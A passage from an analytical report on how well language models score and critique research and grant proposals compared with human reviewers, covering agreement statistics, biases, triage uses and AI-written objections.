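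| Judge | Pairs in the panel's order | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reviewer | 83.1% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.3% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 59.8% | 30% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with the panel's average ranking almost as often as a human reviewer did when comparing pairs of proposals. The human figure is probably a little too high, because each reviewer's own ranking counts toward that average. But this task was easier than the one in *TASTE*. Every team submitted a first draft and a revised version, so many of the pairs compared a proposal with an improved version of itself.

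The study also shows why a funder should test a model's rankings and not just its scores. Qwen 2.5's scores were about as close to the panel's average as an individual reviewer's were, but its rankings were almost unrelated to the panel's. A model can stay fairly close to the average by giving every proposal a middling score, but such scores don't help a funder choose between proposals.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) found a similar level of agreement on 50 AI-written proposals. Two human experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56, and the three best AI judges' scores each had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. The paper treats these figures as comparable, but an average is less noisy than one person's score. A third expert who resembled the first two should correlate with their average at about 0.63, so the models were probably slightly worse than another expert.

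Results are weaker for real grant applications. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model tested was Gemma 3 27B, which is small enough to run inside the funder's secure system. Its scores, averaged over ten readings, correlated at 0.19 with a single reviewer's scores, while two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24. By the conversion used earlier for grant reviewers, the model and a reviewer would put about 56% of pairs of applications in the same order, compared with about 58% for two reviewers.

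The gap was wider for panel members, whose scores correlated at 0.38 with one another but only 0.14 with the model's. The panel members had all read the same reviews before scoring, which would make them agree more. The model received only two sections of each application, and larger models might do better. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that the model is too weak to replace experts at the panel stage.

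Replacing reviewers with AI models could also reward applicants for using AI. In the student study, GPT-4.1 scored proposals that teams had written with AI help 0.13 points higher on average than the rest, while the human panel gave the two groups the same average. Chen and colleagues had few proposals, and the difference between the model and the panel could be chance (*p* = 0.06). *IdeaScientist* also measured how much each judge favoured systems from its own model family, and found negligible bias for one Qwen model and a larger bias for a Claude model.

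### Adding a vote

A model that is worse than a reviewer can still improve a panel if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers score each application and their scores correlate at 0.24, as in the British data. Their average would put about 71% of pairs of applications in the same order as a very large panel of similar reviewers would. Adding a third reviewer would raise this to about 75%. Adding a model instead, with scores that correlate with each reviewer's at 0.19, would raise it to about 73%, a little over half the improvement from a third reviewer.

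This assumes that the model doesn't share the reviewers' biases. Its own biases are also harder to average out across a funding round. A harsh or eccentric reviewer affects only the applications they read, while a model biased against theoretical work would mark down every theoretical proposal. If several funders used the same model, an applicant it underrated might be rejected by all of them.

Some funders use models only to identify weak applications. The la Caixa Foundation in Spain uses language models to pick out proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people quickly check these before any are rejected. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) describes a more cautious rule in which a proposal misses full review only if the model and two human reviewers all consider it weak. The model can prevent an early rejection but can't make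 one alone. This saves less work than letting the model decide, because two people still have to read the proposal.

Thelwall and colleagues also suggest using a model where a funder would otherwise draw lots. In their data, Gemma ordered 57% to 61% of pairs the same way as the reviewers' average. Agreement would probably be lower among applications close to the funding line, where quality varies less. A lottery also has the advantage of treating every applicant alike.

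### Supplying objections

A model that writes objections doesn't need to rank proposals well, because reviewers can check each point. Most of the evidence concerns whether the points are valid. In the test with altered proposals, Thorne and colleagues found that models detected more of the introduced weaknesses when they reviewed one section at a time. Human assessors judged the comments largely valid, but the comments focused more on whether a proposal met the formal requirements than on whether the research was worth doing.

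Models also miss things that specialists notice. The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research, compared an AI reviewer with experts in a pilot with 55 finished papers, mostly in economics and policy. Its *Grant Proposal* describes the early results, which nobody has yet carefully checked. GPT-5 Pro compared the two sets of criticisms and estimated that the AI reviewer had found all of the experts' main points on one paper but only 40% on another, about child development. The experts on that paper had asked whether a test was valid in India, while the AI reviewer had concentrated on statistical methods.

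Even these estimates may be too generous. On one paper, an expert found a unit conversion error, while the AI reviewer raised a problem with a question's wording that the authors had already acknowledged. GPT-5 Pro scored this as a 90% match. The Unjournal also describes a paper on forest regrowth that experts placed at the 50th percentile and the model at the 87th, although both had supposedly raised mostly the same problems. If the matching was right, the model identified the faults but gave them little weight.

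None of these trials randomly assigned some panels to receive AI-written objections and compared their rankings with those of panels that had none. The Stanford staff found the reports useful, but they might have made equally good decisions after rereading the letters. Objections could make a ranking worse, because reviewers in the medical school experiment lowered their scores after seeing low ones, and a model can produce a plausible complaint about any plan. An organiser who uses a model this way should also ask it for the best case for each proposal, and show reviewers the results only after they have recorded their own scores.
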